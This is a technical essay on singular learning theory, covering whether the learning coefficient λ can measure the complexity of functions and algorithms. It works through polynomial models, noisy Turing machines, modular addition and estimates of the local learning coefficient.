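In the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse wrote: "It is a type error to describe a function as having low RLCT." (RLCT, or real log canonical threshold, is the name for λ in algebraic geometry.) Skalse's reason was that the same function can have a high coefficient in one architecture and a low one in another. The function-level coefficient is also defined only relative to an architecture, so this objection still applies to it. Defining it does answer the narrower objection that λ belongs to parameters and so can't describe functions at all.

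Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parametrization map together, so the theory does take the map into account. He added that the λ/n formula is a real result about generalisation in Bayesian learning. Both points are compatible with Skalse's argument, because the formula holds for many maps but the value of λ depends on the particular map. Finding out which functions are simple for neural networks requires calculating or measuring λ for those networks.

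In the same discussion, Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers behind the local learning coefficient, separated two questions. He thought singular learning theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, apart from several technical gaps. He agreed that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about, and Skalse said that this was exactly the criticism.

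Another commenter compared λ with description length. The length of the shortest program for a function depends on the programming language, yet people still use it as a measure of complexity. On this view, the architecture corresponds to the language, and the important comparison is between the coefficients of different functions within the same architecture.

Another gap is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent. Skalse didn't press this point because he considers the two empirically similar. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

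### The polynomial example

Skalse supported the criticism with a model that has 15 weights and produces polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The training data consist of one point, (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considered the constant 1 the simplest of these but argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. A learner biased towards low λ would then select x⁴, the most complicated candidate.

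The calculation gives a different result. Suppose first that the inputs fill an interval, and let each function in turn be the truth. The mean squared difference between two polynomials of degree four lies within constant factors of the sum of the squared differences between their five coefficients. K is therefore comparable to a sum of five squares, and no weight appears in more than one of them. Each square contributes 1/2 to λ:

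- If the target coefficient is nonzero, as in (θ₂θ₃ − 1)², the loss is quadratic in the product and the other directions are free. The contribution is 1/2, with multiplicity 1.
- If the target coefficient is zero, as in (θ₂θ₃)², at least one weight in the product is zero. The contribution is again 1/2, and its multiplicity is the number of weights that are zero.

So λ = 5/2 at every parameter, for every function that the model can produce, and only the multiplicity varies. Lin's rule for a sum of separate terms is to add their multiplicities and subtract one for each addition. For the zero function, the five multiplicities can be as high as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the maximum total is 15 − 4 = 11. For x⁴, the first coefficient is nonzero, but its multiplicity is 1 either way, so the maximum is also 11. For the constant 1, the product of five weights is nonzero and contributes 1 instead of 5,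 so the maximum is 7. Some comments quote an earlier version of the model, in which θ₁ is the constant term and the product of five weights multiplies x⁴. In that version, the maximum is 7 for x⁴ and 11 for the constant 1, but λ is still 5/2 at every parameter.

Counting free directions fails here because they aren't independent. At the parameter for x⁴ with θ₁ = 1 and every other weight zero, we can change any one of the other 14 weights without changing the function. If we could change all 14 freely at the same time, λ would be 1/2. But changing θ₂ and θ₃ together adds an x³ term, and similar combinations affect the other coefficients.

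With Skalse's actual training data, a single point at x = 1, the coefficient is also the same for all the candidates. The loss is (f(1) − 1)², and the candidates all have the same output at x = 1, so they belong to one fibre. Changing θ₁ always changes f(1) to first order, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere on that fibre.

The example therefore doesn't show that x⁴ has a lower coefficient than 1. But the bias that concerned Skalse exists, and we can calculate it directly. We can compare 0.5x⁴ with 0.5, which avoids targets at the edge of the range, by drawing each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1. All five coefficients are about 5,300 times more likely to fall within 0.01 of their targets for 0.5x⁴ than for 0.5. Almost all of the difference comes from the product of five weights, which is within 0.01 of zero 51% of the time and within 0.01 of 0.5 only about 0.01% of the time. With a tolerance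 of 0.0001, the ratio is about 50,000. Two functions can have the same λ and very different prior probabilities, because the probability also depends on the multiplicity and the constant c in the volume law.

A small change to the model makes Skalse's claim true for λ as well. Replace each product with a power of a single weight:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵

A zero target for the constant term now gives the loss θ₅¹⁰, which contributes 1/10 to the coefficient, while a nonzero target contributes 1/2. The coefficient is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant 1, so the general argument still holds despite the error in the example.

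Supporters and critics agreed more than the post's title suggests. Liam Carroll called the polynomial pathological and expected λ to correlate reasonably well with description length in practice. Skalse agreed on both points for neural networks, but maintained that the correlation is an extra assumption that singular learning theory doesn't prove. Another commenter sketched a possible justification for this assumption. If a narrow network generates the data and a wider one learns from them, the spare units lower λ, as in the tanh table above. This supports a preference for simple functions only if we want to call the functions of narrow networks simple.

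### Model complexity and model-independent complexity

Lau and colleagues responded to Skalse by distinguishing two kinds of complexity. Model complexity describes how hard it is for a particular model to represent something, and the number of parameters is a familiar measure of it. Model-independent complexity belongs to the task itself. They place λ in the first category and illustrate the difference with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1:

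f_w(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is simple, such as the identity function, and f₂ is complicated, such as a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1 and f₂ at w = 0. Near w = 1, the factor 1 − w⁸ is about 8(1 − w), so the error is proportional to the distance from 1, which makes the loss quadratic and gives λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, the error is proportional to w⁸, so the loss scales as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16.

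The output is within 10⁻⁴ of f₂, as a fraction of the difference between f₁ and f₂, for any w from 0 to 0.32. It is equally close to f₁ only when w is within 0.0000125 of 1. The volume for the lookup table, here the length of its interval, is therefore about 25,000 times larger.

Each of the two functions is produced by only one parameter, so taking a minimum over the fibre changes nothing. Swapping f₁ and f₂ in the formula swaps their coefficients, although the model can still produce the same set of functions. The ranking comes entirely from using w⁸ to move between the two functions.

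Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They suggest, as a direction for research, that λ might be independent of the model within some broad class of neural networks.

### Comparison with Kolmogorov complexity

The standard model-independent measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. It depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal machine. But as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains, changing the machine changes the complexity by at most an additive constant. The constant is the same for every function because it is the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other.

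This limits the analogy between architectures and programming languages. An unusual language can rank any one lookup table as simpler than the identity function, much as the w⁸ model does. But it can't do this for all complicated functions at once, because the gaps in program length between functions grow without limit while the constant stays fixed. By contrast, λ in a network with d weights is between 0 and d/2, so the values from two fixed networks differ by at most a constant. When a commenter conjectured a similar equivalence for λ, Skalse pointed out that these bounds could make it trivially true. A useful theorem would have to show that different architectures rank functions in roughly the same order, and the w⁸ example rules this out for models in general.

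Murfet described Kolmogorov complexity as an absolute measure of the information needed to specify a program from scratch, and λ as a relative measure of the information needed to refine parameters that are already almost right. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) combines the two measures in one formula. It starts from the Solomonoff distribution M, which assigns to a string of data the probability that a universal machine produces it when fed random bits. Short programs are more likely to occur by chance, so M gives higher probability to data with short explanations.

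Their proof constructs a single program that imitates a Bayesian model. The program begins with a cube containing the whole parameter region. Before producing the data point at step t, it divides the current cube into smaller ones and picks one at random according to the prior, repeating this until the cube's width is below a constant times 1/t². It then draws the data point from the distribution at the centre of the cube. Using the centre instead of another parameter in the cube changes the log-probability of that data point by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 however long the program runs, so the probability that it outputs a given dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability under the Bayesian model. This gives

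−log M(data) ≤ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

where L_n(w₀) is the average loss of an optimal parameter on the data, and the last term stays bounded (in probability) as n grows. Part of it is the cost of describing the model itself, which depends on neither n nor the data.

In the w⁸ model, the complexity of the lookup table is counted in the description of the model rather than in the coefficient. Suppose the table contains 1,000 random bits. With a million data points, λ log₂ n is about 8.7 bits lower for the table than for the identity function. But the description of the model has to include the table, which adds about 1,000 bits whichever function is true. If the identity function is true, a shorter program can compute it without including the table, whereas any program that reproduces the table needs its 1,000 bits. The universal distribution therefore gives more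 weight to the identity function, even though the table has the lower coefficient within this model.

The formula is only an upper bound, and it can be loose. If a short program computes the true distribution exactly, −log M exceeds the ideal code length by at most a constant, with no log n term. A Bayesian learner whose smooth prior gives no special weight to that distribution still needs λ log n of extra code length to learn it. The coefficient thus measures the extra code length needed to learn within a given model, and it can be positive even for functions that are very easy to describe.

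### Comparison with the prior probability of a function

Skalse's preferred explanation of generalisation uses the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a given function. Research on this probability began with networks that output only 0 or 1. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sampled the weights of a fully connected ReLU network and recorded which Boolean function it computed. The probability of a function f roughly followed 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is a complexity measure based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that these probabilities vary by orders of magnitude and explains how they could lead to generalisation. A learner that guesses random weights until it fits the data needs about 1/P attempts to find a function with probability P, so it can find a simple target fairly quickly.

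The function-level coefficient is closely related to this probability but not identical. With real-valued outputs, the probability of hitting one function exactly is usually zero, so we allow a tolerance. Let P_ε(f) be the prior probability of parameters with K_f below ε. For a smooth positive prior, P_ε(f) follows the volume law, so λ is the rate at which the function's prior probability falls as the tolerance shrinks. Troiani and Murfet cite a 2026 result by Hennick and Dellago that expresses λ as the limit of log P_ε(f)/log ε. The probability at any fixed tolerance also depends on m and c, so 0.5x⁴ and 0.5 could share a coefficient in the polynomial model and still differ in probability by a factor of thousands.

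When a network computes a Boolean function and only the final 0 or 1 counts, small changes to the weights usually leave every output on a finite set of inputs unchanged. A function's fibre then has positive volume, and P_ε(f) approaches a positive limit instead of zero. The exponent is 0 for every such function, so only c differs between them. The experiments on Boolean functions therefore provide no direct evidence about λ.

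Prior probability has a general link to Kolmogorov complexity that λ lacks. If a short program describes the architecture and the prior, we can specify a function f by giving that program plus about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to pick out f. The Kolmogorov complexity of f can't exceed this total by more than a constant, so functions that are hard to describe must have low probability. The converse is false, because a function can be easy to describe and still be improbable in a particular architecture. The inequality holds for every learner with a short description, so it doesn't explain what is special about neural networks. *Solomonoff induction* makes the related point that any predictor has a bias towards simplicity under some measure of description length.

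Another way to define a function's complexity is to minimise the size of the weights over its fibre. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that standard methods of keeping weights small already strongly favour algorithmically simple functions. The minimum weight size can disagree with λ even in the two-weight network f(x) = abx. Among the parameters that compute the function sx, the smallest value of a² + b² is 2|s|, so a steeper line counts as more complex. The function-level coefficient, however, is 1/2 for every slope. At slope zero, only the multiplicity changes, from 1 to 2.

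## Does the coefficient distinguish algorithms that compute the same function?

The local learning coefficient λ can differ between two programs that compute the same function, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. It depends on how the output responds to small changes in the program, and two programs that take the same steps on every input can have different coefficients because they respond differently to such changes. Programs that take different steps can also have the same coefficient.

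This is hard to test in neural networks because there is no agreed way to say which algorithm a set of weights carries out. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025, revised September 2026) instead studies Turing machines, whose algorithms are explicit lists of rules. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table with a general rule for the same arithmetic problem.

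### Turing machines with errors

A Turing machine works on a tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At every step, it finds the rule for its current state and the symbol under its head. The rule gives a symbol to write, a next state and a move (left, right or stay). The list of rules is the machine's code, which another machine, the simulator, can read and carry out.

Codes are discrete, so an ordinary code has no neighbours whose volume we could measure. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) adds neighbours by letting the simulator misread the code. For example, a noisy code might give the next state as "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. The error probabilities are the coordinates of a continuous space, and the exact code is the corner where they are all zero. Three symbols and two states give six rules. Each rule has two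 possible wrong symbols, one wrong next state and two wrong moves, so the space has 6 × 5 = 30 dimensions.

The simulator takes a fresh reading every time it uses an entry, so it can read the same entry correctly once and wrongly the next time. Murfet and Troiani call a record of which readings are wrong an error syndrome. They replace the excess loss K with H(w), the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer. They add a tiny amount of noise to every output, which keeps K within constant factors of H, so both have the same λ.

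How fast H rises depends on how the machine uses an entry. Suppose the simulator reads an entry three times, each time with error probability w. If one wrong reading is enough to make the answer wrong, the probability of a wrong answer is 1 − (1 − w)³, or about 3w. H is then about 9w², and λ = 1/2. If the machine takes a majority vote of the three readings, the answer is wrong only when at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3w² − 2w³. H is then about 9w⁴, and λ = 1/4. The two machines give the same answers at w = 0, but at w = 0.01 the machine without the vote is wrong about 3% of the time and the machine with it about 0.03%.

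The main theorem in *Programs as Singularities* extends this calculation to whole machines. Let w_i be the probability of error i, and let A_i(x) be the number of error syndromes whose only wrong reading is error i and that change the answer on input x. To first order, the probability of a wrong answer on x is the sum of A_i(x)w_i over all i. The second derivative of H with respect to w_i and w_j is therefore twice the average of A_i(x)A_j(x) over the inputs. The theorem gives a similar formula for every higher Taylor coefficient of H, using counts of syndromes with several wrong readings.

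### Two machines that look for an A

Murfet and Troiani apply the theorem to a small problem called detectA. A machine receives a string of As and Bs, starts in the state "reject" on the first symbol, and must end in "accept" if the string contains an A. Two machines, M₀ and M₁, both do this. Clift and colleagues' sampling approach to program synthesis found M₁ automatically.

| Symbol and state | M₀: write, next state, move | M₁: write, next state, move |
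|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right |
| blank, accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A, reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A, accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| B, reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right |
| B, accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |

M₀ leaves the string unchanged and stops moving when it finds an A. M₁ erases what it reads and turns back to the left. The inputs are A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely, and each machine runs for two steps.

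The comparison in the paper covers one error, reading "reject" instead of "accept" as the next state in the rule for (A, reject). In both machines, a single wrong reading of this entry changes the answer only on BA, and in only one way. Along this direction, H is w²/6 to leading order for both machines, so both have λ = 1/2.

For M₀, the paper also computes the second derivatives in all 30 directions. Only six of the 30 errors can change an answer on their own. Four are wrong next states in the rules for (blank, reject), (A, reject), (A, accept) and (B, reject). The other two are the wrong moves in the rule for (B, reject). Both wrong moves and the wrong next state for (A, reject) affect only the input BA, so their effects are multiples of one another and the Hessian has rank 4 instead of 6.

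This creates two further flat directions, but they don't affect the volume. Moving along either one raises the probability of one error and lowers that of another so that their effects cancel. At M₀ all the error probabilities are already zero, so lowering one would make it negative, and these directions therefore lead out of the space of noisy codes.

### Does any pair of machines differ?

Murfet and Troiani don't calculate λ on the full 30-dimensional space for either machine or give an example of two equivalent machines with different coefficients. Their theorem allows such a pair, because machines that give the same answers can have different error counts. For machines this small, we can find λ by hand.

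Since error probabilities can't be negative, the effects of different errors can't cancel. Near an exact code, the probability of a wrong answer therefore lies within constant factors of a sum of products, with one product for each combination of errors that changes an answer. This gives two bounds:

- Suppose the machine answers every input correctly as long as none of s particular errors occurs. Keeping their s probabilities below √ε then keeps H below a constant times ε. This region has a volume proportional to ε^(s/2), so λ is at most s/2.
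- An error that can change an answer by itself must have a probability below a constant times √ε. If there are k such errors, λ is at least k/2.

Both M₀ and M₁ answer correctly if the simulator makes no mistake about the six next states or about the move for (B, reject). An input that starts with A puts the machine into "accept", and every rule for that state keeps it there. If the input starts with B, the head moves right and the second symbol decides the answer. Each rule has one possible wrong next state, and (B, reject) has two possible wrong moves. That makes eight possible errors, so λ is at most 4.

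Six of these eight errors can each change an answer on their own, so λ is at least 3. The other two are wrong next states in rules that the machine doesn't reach on these inputs, and they can change an answer only in combination with other errors. In M₀, for example, a wrong next state for (B, accept), with probability p, matters only if the simulated current symbol is also B. This happens if the simulator writes B over the A, with probability r, or moves right onto a B, with probability s. This adds a term p²(r² + s²) to H, which has exponent 1/2. The remaining error adds another 1/2, as do the corresponding errors in M₁. Both machines therefore have λ = 4.

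Let M₂ be M₀ with one entry changed, so that the next state for (B, accept) is "reject". M₀ never uses this entry, because it enters "accept" only on an A and then stays on that A. M₂ therefore takes the same steps as M₀ on every input.

Errors affect M₂ differently because of how the simulator looks up rules. It compares the six rules in order with the current symbol and state, and keeps the instructions of the last rule that matches. For each comparison, it rereads the earlier entries that determined the symbol and state. Suppose the symbol is A, but the simulator takes it to be B when it reaches the last rule, (B, accept). The rule for (A, accept) has already matched, but (B, accept) now matches too and overrides it. This doesn't change the answer in M₀, where both rules give "accept", but it makes the answer wrong in M₂, where the last rule gives "reject".

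Writing B over the A or moving right onto a B can therefore change M₂'s answer without any other error. This brings the total number of such errors to eight, and together they contribute 4 to λ. As before, the wrong next state for (blank, accept) contributes another 1/2 through combinations with other errors.

| Machine | Steps compared with M₀ | Errors that change an answer alone | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
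| M₀ | – | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| M₁ | Different | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| M₂ | Identical | 8 | 9/2 | 2 |

The equivalent machines M₀ and M₂ have different coefficients, but the difference comes from a rule that neither machine uses. With n data points, the ratio of the posterior probability near M₀ to that near M₂ grows like √n, up to a logarithmic factor. M₀ and M₁ treat the tape quite differently, yet they have the same coefficient and differ only in their multiplicity m, which favours M₁ by a factor of about log n. Murfet and Troiani expect terms beyond λ log n to matter in problems of this kind.

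The difference between M₀ and M₂ also depends on the simulator. If the rule for (A, accept) came last in the list, it would override the mistake, and M₂ would have λ = 4 as well. *Programs as Singularities* gives a more extreme case, in which the simulator recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it, so the structure of that part has no effect on the loss.

### Error correction

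The majority vote is an example of error correction, for which Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound. Suppose only d_J kinds of error can occur, and the machine still answers correctly whenever at most C readings are wrong. If every error probability is below δ, the probability of more than C wrong readings is at most a constant times δ^(C+1), and H is at most a constant times δ^(2(C+1)). H therefore stays below a multiple of ε if δ is ε^(1/(2(C+1))). The region where all d_J probabilities are below δ has volume δ^(d_J), so

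λ ≤ d_J/(2(C + 1))

The majority vote has d_J = 1 and C = 1, and its λ of 1/4 equals the bound.

The bound applies only to the restricted model, in which every other kind of error is impossible. On the full space, a wrong next state at the last step can change the answer, and no later step can correct it. C is then 0 and the bound is d/2, or 15 for detectA, which is no better than the value for a regular model.

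For M₀, Murfet and Troiani exclude the six errors that can each change an answer on their own. This leaves a 24-dimensional model in which the machine corrects any single error, so λ is at most 24/4 = 6. By the counting argument above, the exact value for this restricted model is only 1. The bound is higher because it includes all 24 errors, though most of them never affect the answers, even in combination.

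Correcting errors usually takes extra rules, which the simulator can also misread. Each new rule adds dimensions in which the loss can rise. Murfet and Troiani call it an important open question whether a Turing machine can correct errors well enough to lower λ overall.

Murfet had introduced the idea in a post, *Simple versus short* (2024), which argues that the Bayesian preference for low λ is more than a preference for short programs. Entries that a program never uses lower λ relative to the number of dimensions, which favours short programs. But error correction can also lower λ, even if it lengthens the program. Murfet noted that nobody knows whether neural network training has a similar preference.

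### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani argue that the Bayesian posterior depends on the internal structure of the algorithms in a model, and that it favours programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". They call this view structural Bayesianism and propose it as an alternative to the usual view, in which Bayesian inference compares hypotheses only by their predictions and prior probabilities.

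Parts of this argument are theorems. Watanabe's results imply that, with enough data, the posterior puts more probability near the solution with the lower λ. In the noisy-code model, the counts of output-changing errors determine the Taylor series of H, and H determines λ.

The link between error counts and internal structure rests on examples, since there is no general definition of a program's internal structure. One example is a machine that sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with separate rules. An error in the rules for one group can't affect the other group, so the product A_i(x)A_j(x) is zero on every input when i and j belong to different groups. The Hessian then has a block of zeros that reflects the separation. λ reduces this information to one number, so machines with different Hessians can easily have the same coefficient, as M₀ and M₁ do.

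M₀ and M₂ show that the relevant structure also includes instructions that never run. One could defend structural Bayesianism by counting a program's response to faults as part of its structure, and M₀ is arguably the better design because its unused rule would give the right answer if it ran. But structure in this sense includes more than the algorithm in the ordinary sense, which is the sequence of steps the program carries out.

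The extension to neural networks is a hypothesis. Murfet wrote in a later comment on *Simple versus short* that the idea is the conceptual foundation for interpretability research at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. *Patterning* (2026) relies on the same idea when it describes λ as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among alternatives with equal loss. Its method selects between two algorithms by changing the training data to raise the coefficient of the unwanted one.

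### A lookup table and a shared rule

Lžičař considers addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 5, there are 25 pairs (a, b) and five possible answers. The target distribution gives the correct answer a probability of, say, 83% and divides the rest equally among the other four.

A model produces these probabilities from five scores, called logits, for each pair. Adding the same number to all five scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so there are four independent ways to change the prediction for each pair. Lžičař compares two ways of producing the scores:

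- A lookup table stores separate scores for every pair. It allows 25 × 4 = 100 independent changes.
- A shared rule stores a single list of five scores and gives answer y the score at position y − a − b, modulo 5. It allows only four independent changes, each of which affects all 25 pairs.

Every answer has a positive probability, so the excess loss is quadratic in each independent change. This gives λ = 50 for the table and λ = 2 for the rule, or p²(p − 1)/2 and (p − 1)/2 for general p. With a million data points, the complexity term λ log₂ n is about 997 bits for the table and 40 bits for the rule, although both give the same predictions.

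Lžičař defines an implementation chart as a specified family of allowed changes around a fixed set of predictions. The paper's main theorem gives the number of independent changes for any chart in which a finite group of symmetries forces different inputs to share their scores. This number equals the number of orbits of input–output pairs minus the number of orbits of inputs, where an orbit is a set of items that the symmetries can turn into one another.

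In modular addition, the symmetries add s to a, t to b and s + t to y. They can turn any pair (a, b) into any other, so the inputs form one orbit. They never change y − a − b, so the 125 combinations of a, b and y form five orbits, one for each value of this difference. The count is the number of orbits of input–output pairs minus the number of orbits of inputs, which is 5 − 1 = 4. The theorem works because a shared change assigns one number to each orbit of input–output pairs, and for each orbit of inputs, one combination of these numbers adds a constant to all the scores and so has no effect.

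### One model instead of two

The values 50 and 2 belong to different models, so they don't show that λ varies between two parameters of one network. In the lookup model, only one setting of the scores gives the target predictions, apart from added constants. Copying the shared rule's scores into the table produces that setting, with λ = 50. Lžičař also notes that the shared rule regains the lookup value once the model allows arbitrary changes to the table. Depending on which changes are allowed, the same predictions can have any coefficient from 0 to 50 in steps of 1/2.

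To compare the mechanisms within one model, we can add the rule and the table together:

scores = rule(θ) + c × table(T)

θ has four adjustable numbers, T has 100, and c is a single weight connecting the table to the output. Let θ* be the setting at which the rule alone gives the target. All the parameters listed below compute the same function.

| θ | c | T | What produces the answers | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
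| θ* | 0 | anything | The rule, with the table disconnected | 5/2 |
| 0 | 1 | the target scores | The table | 50 |
| θ* | 1 | 0 | The rule, with an empty table connected | 50 |

When c is 0, changing the table T alone has no effect. The four numbers in θ contribute 2 to λ, and c, which can connect the table, contributes 1/2. When c is 1, small changes to T can alter each prediction independently, so λ is 50.

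In this model, the same function can therefore have very different coefficients. But λ depends on whether the table is connected, not on whether it produces the answers. In the last row, the rule produces all the answers, as it does in the first, but the coefficient is still 50.

This model also explains an apparent conflict with the earlier results on dead units. Lžičař proves that adding inert or duplicated coordinates to a chart leaves λ unchanged, under mild conditions on the chart and the prior, but dead and duplicated units both raised λ in the earlier tanh network.

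The theorem requires that the extra coordinates add no new functions, even when all the coordinates vary. If we fix c at 0, the entries of T meet this condition and λ is 2, the same as for the rule alone. If c can vary, a small change to it connects the table, and λ rises to 5/2. A dead tanh unit with a zero outgoing weight is like the table when c can vary, because a small change to that weight makes the unit active. For duplicates, the theorem covers coordinates u₁ and u₂ that enter only as the sum u₁ + u₂. Duplicated tanh units don't satisfy this condition, since their incoming weights can vary separately. A ReLU unit that still outputs zero on all the data after any small change satisfies the theorem's condition and adds nothing to λ.

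### Trained networks and negative controls

Lžičař also counted the independent changes in two trained networks, an ordinary tanh network with two hidden layers of 64 units and a network with the shared rule built into its architecture. Both learned the complete addition table with 100% accuracy. For the ordinary network, Lžičař counted the changes twice, first allowing any change to the weights and then keeping only the part of each output change that a shared rule could produce.

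| p | Ordinary network, all changes | Ordinary network, shared part only | Network with the rule built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 294 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 1,210 | 10 | 10 |

The counts match the theory and were the same in every training run (three each for p = 5 and p = 7, two for p = 11). But for p = 5 and p = 7, Lžičař found the same counts in untrained networks with random weights. The counts therefore reflect the architecture and the choice of allowed changes, and are not evidence that the ordinary network learned a shared rule.

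With p = 5, the ordinary network has 5,189 weights, but the 25 inputs permit at most 100 independent changes. At any parameter that fits the target exactly and reaches this maximum, the loss is quadratic in 100 directions and constant in the rest, so λ = 50. The value is therefore the same whether the network has memorised the table or found the rule, as long as the data cover every input and the network can adjust each answer separately.

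A third experiment tested whether interventions can identify the right chart when the mechanism is known. Lžičař used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, to build two transformers that detect an "a" followed immediately by a "b". The transformers use different intermediate steps, but their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 test sequences. At each of four intermediate steps, Lžičař removed a pair of internal features that the compiler had identified and recorded how the outputs changed. Lžičař then tested which pairs of directions inside the network could account for this change on sequences left out of the fit.

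The compiler's pair left almost no error. The other named pairs left at least 67% of the change unexplained on average. The best of 500 random pairs left between 1% and 6% unexplained, depending on the step.

The negative controls limit what we can conclude from this success. At the final output step of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair. At the intermediate steps, the comparison had only let the strength of each direction change separately. When Lžičař let each candidate mix its two directions freely, nearly all the random pairs matched the compiler's pair at three of the four steps. The method can therefore test a proposed mechanism when there is independent evidence about which changes to allow, but it can't discover the mechanism from the predictions. The experiment also didn't measure λ for either transformer, so it doesn't show whether their coefficients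 differ.

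## What have measurements on neural networks shown?

Experiments have confirmed that rescaling a ReLU network can leave its estimated local learning coefficient unchanged. Researchers have not yet tested whether dead and duplicated units can give networks that compute the same function different coefficients. They have found networks with nearly equal training loss and different estimates, but those networks give different outputs on new inputs, so they compute different functions.

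### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate λ(w) by drawing parameters w′ near w and measuring how much higher their loss is on average:

λ̂(w) = nβ × (average of L_n(w′) − L_n(w))

Here L_n is the average loss on n data points and β is 1/log n. The probability density of drawing w′ is proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w′) − (γ/2)‖w′ − w‖²)

The first term favours parameters with low loss. The second is a Gaussian pull towards w, which replaces the small ball in the definition of λ. In a direction that doesn't affect the loss, the draws spread out by about 1/√γ.

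The formula works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the average of K under the weights e^(−tK) is exactly λ/t, so multiplying by t = nβ recovers λ. A multiplicity m above 1 lowers the result. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) gives the correction as (m − 1)/log(nβ), which is about 0.09 for m = 2 and a million data points.

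The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch of data and adds Gaussian noise. If the steps are too small, the draws don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that raise it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) therefore looks for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tunes the sampler on deep linear networks, where the correct value is known from theory. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates close to the theoretical values on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights.

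### The rescaling test

Lau and colleagues also tested the invariance they had proved for λ. They rescaled two adjacent layers of a small feedforward ReLU network, using factors α that covered eight orders of magnitude, and estimated the coefficient for each α. The estimate stayed the same, within statistical error.

This required a correction to the sampler. Dividing a layer by 100 makes the loss 100 times as sensitive to changes in its weights, so the original steps become far too large. Lau and colleagues gave each layer its own step size, which they set by hand from α. Their printed formula gives the most sensitive layer the largest steps, so it probably contains an error. In ordinary use α is unknown, so the sampler would have to adapt its step sizes as it runs. Lau and colleagues describe the experiment as an easy case and didn't test invariance in general.

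Better steps alone don't make the estimator exactly invariant, because the pull depends on ordinary distance, which rescaling changes. Consider a single ReLU unit a max(0, bx + c) that computes max(0, x), with inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1. Its coefficient is λ = 1, half from the slope and half from the position of the kink. Now multiply b and c by α and divide a by α. With a million data points and γ = 1, a perfect sampler would give the following estimates, if we approximate the loss as quadratic:

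| α | λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |

At α = 1,000, moving the kink by 0.01 requires changing c by 10, which the pull makes extremely unlikely. The kink is effectively fixed, so only the slope contributes to the estimate. More data or a weaker pull would bring the estimate back to 1. The invariance proof applies in the limit of small tolerances, but an estimate always uses a finite tolerance and a finite distance.

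*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. When a network has dead or duplicated units, λ itself can vary between weights that compute the same function, so a good estimate of λ should vary too.

### Equal training loss is not equal function

In the best-known comparison of networks with similar training loss, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, changing one setting at a time and repeating each run five times. The training loss reached almost zero in most runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower estimates of the local learning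 coefficient and higher test accuracy.

The networks have different test accuracies, so they give different answers on some images and aren't functionally equivalent. Their outputs may also differ on the training images, since a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 and one that gives it 0.99999 both have a loss near zero. The estimates could also partly reflect the scale of the weights, because Lau and colleagues kept γ at 1 for every run and different training settings can produce weights of different sizes.

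The work on grokking by Cullen and colleagues comes closer to the question. Grokking is a delayed improvement, in which a network fits its training data early and only much later starts to answer new questions correctly. They trained networks on addition modulo a prime p, with H hidden units that square their inputs, and derived a coefficient for each of two solutions with near-zero training loss:

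- The memorising solution has λ = ½p × min(l, H), where l is the dimension of the space that the hidden units' outputs can span.
- The generalising solution has λ = ½H(3p − 1).

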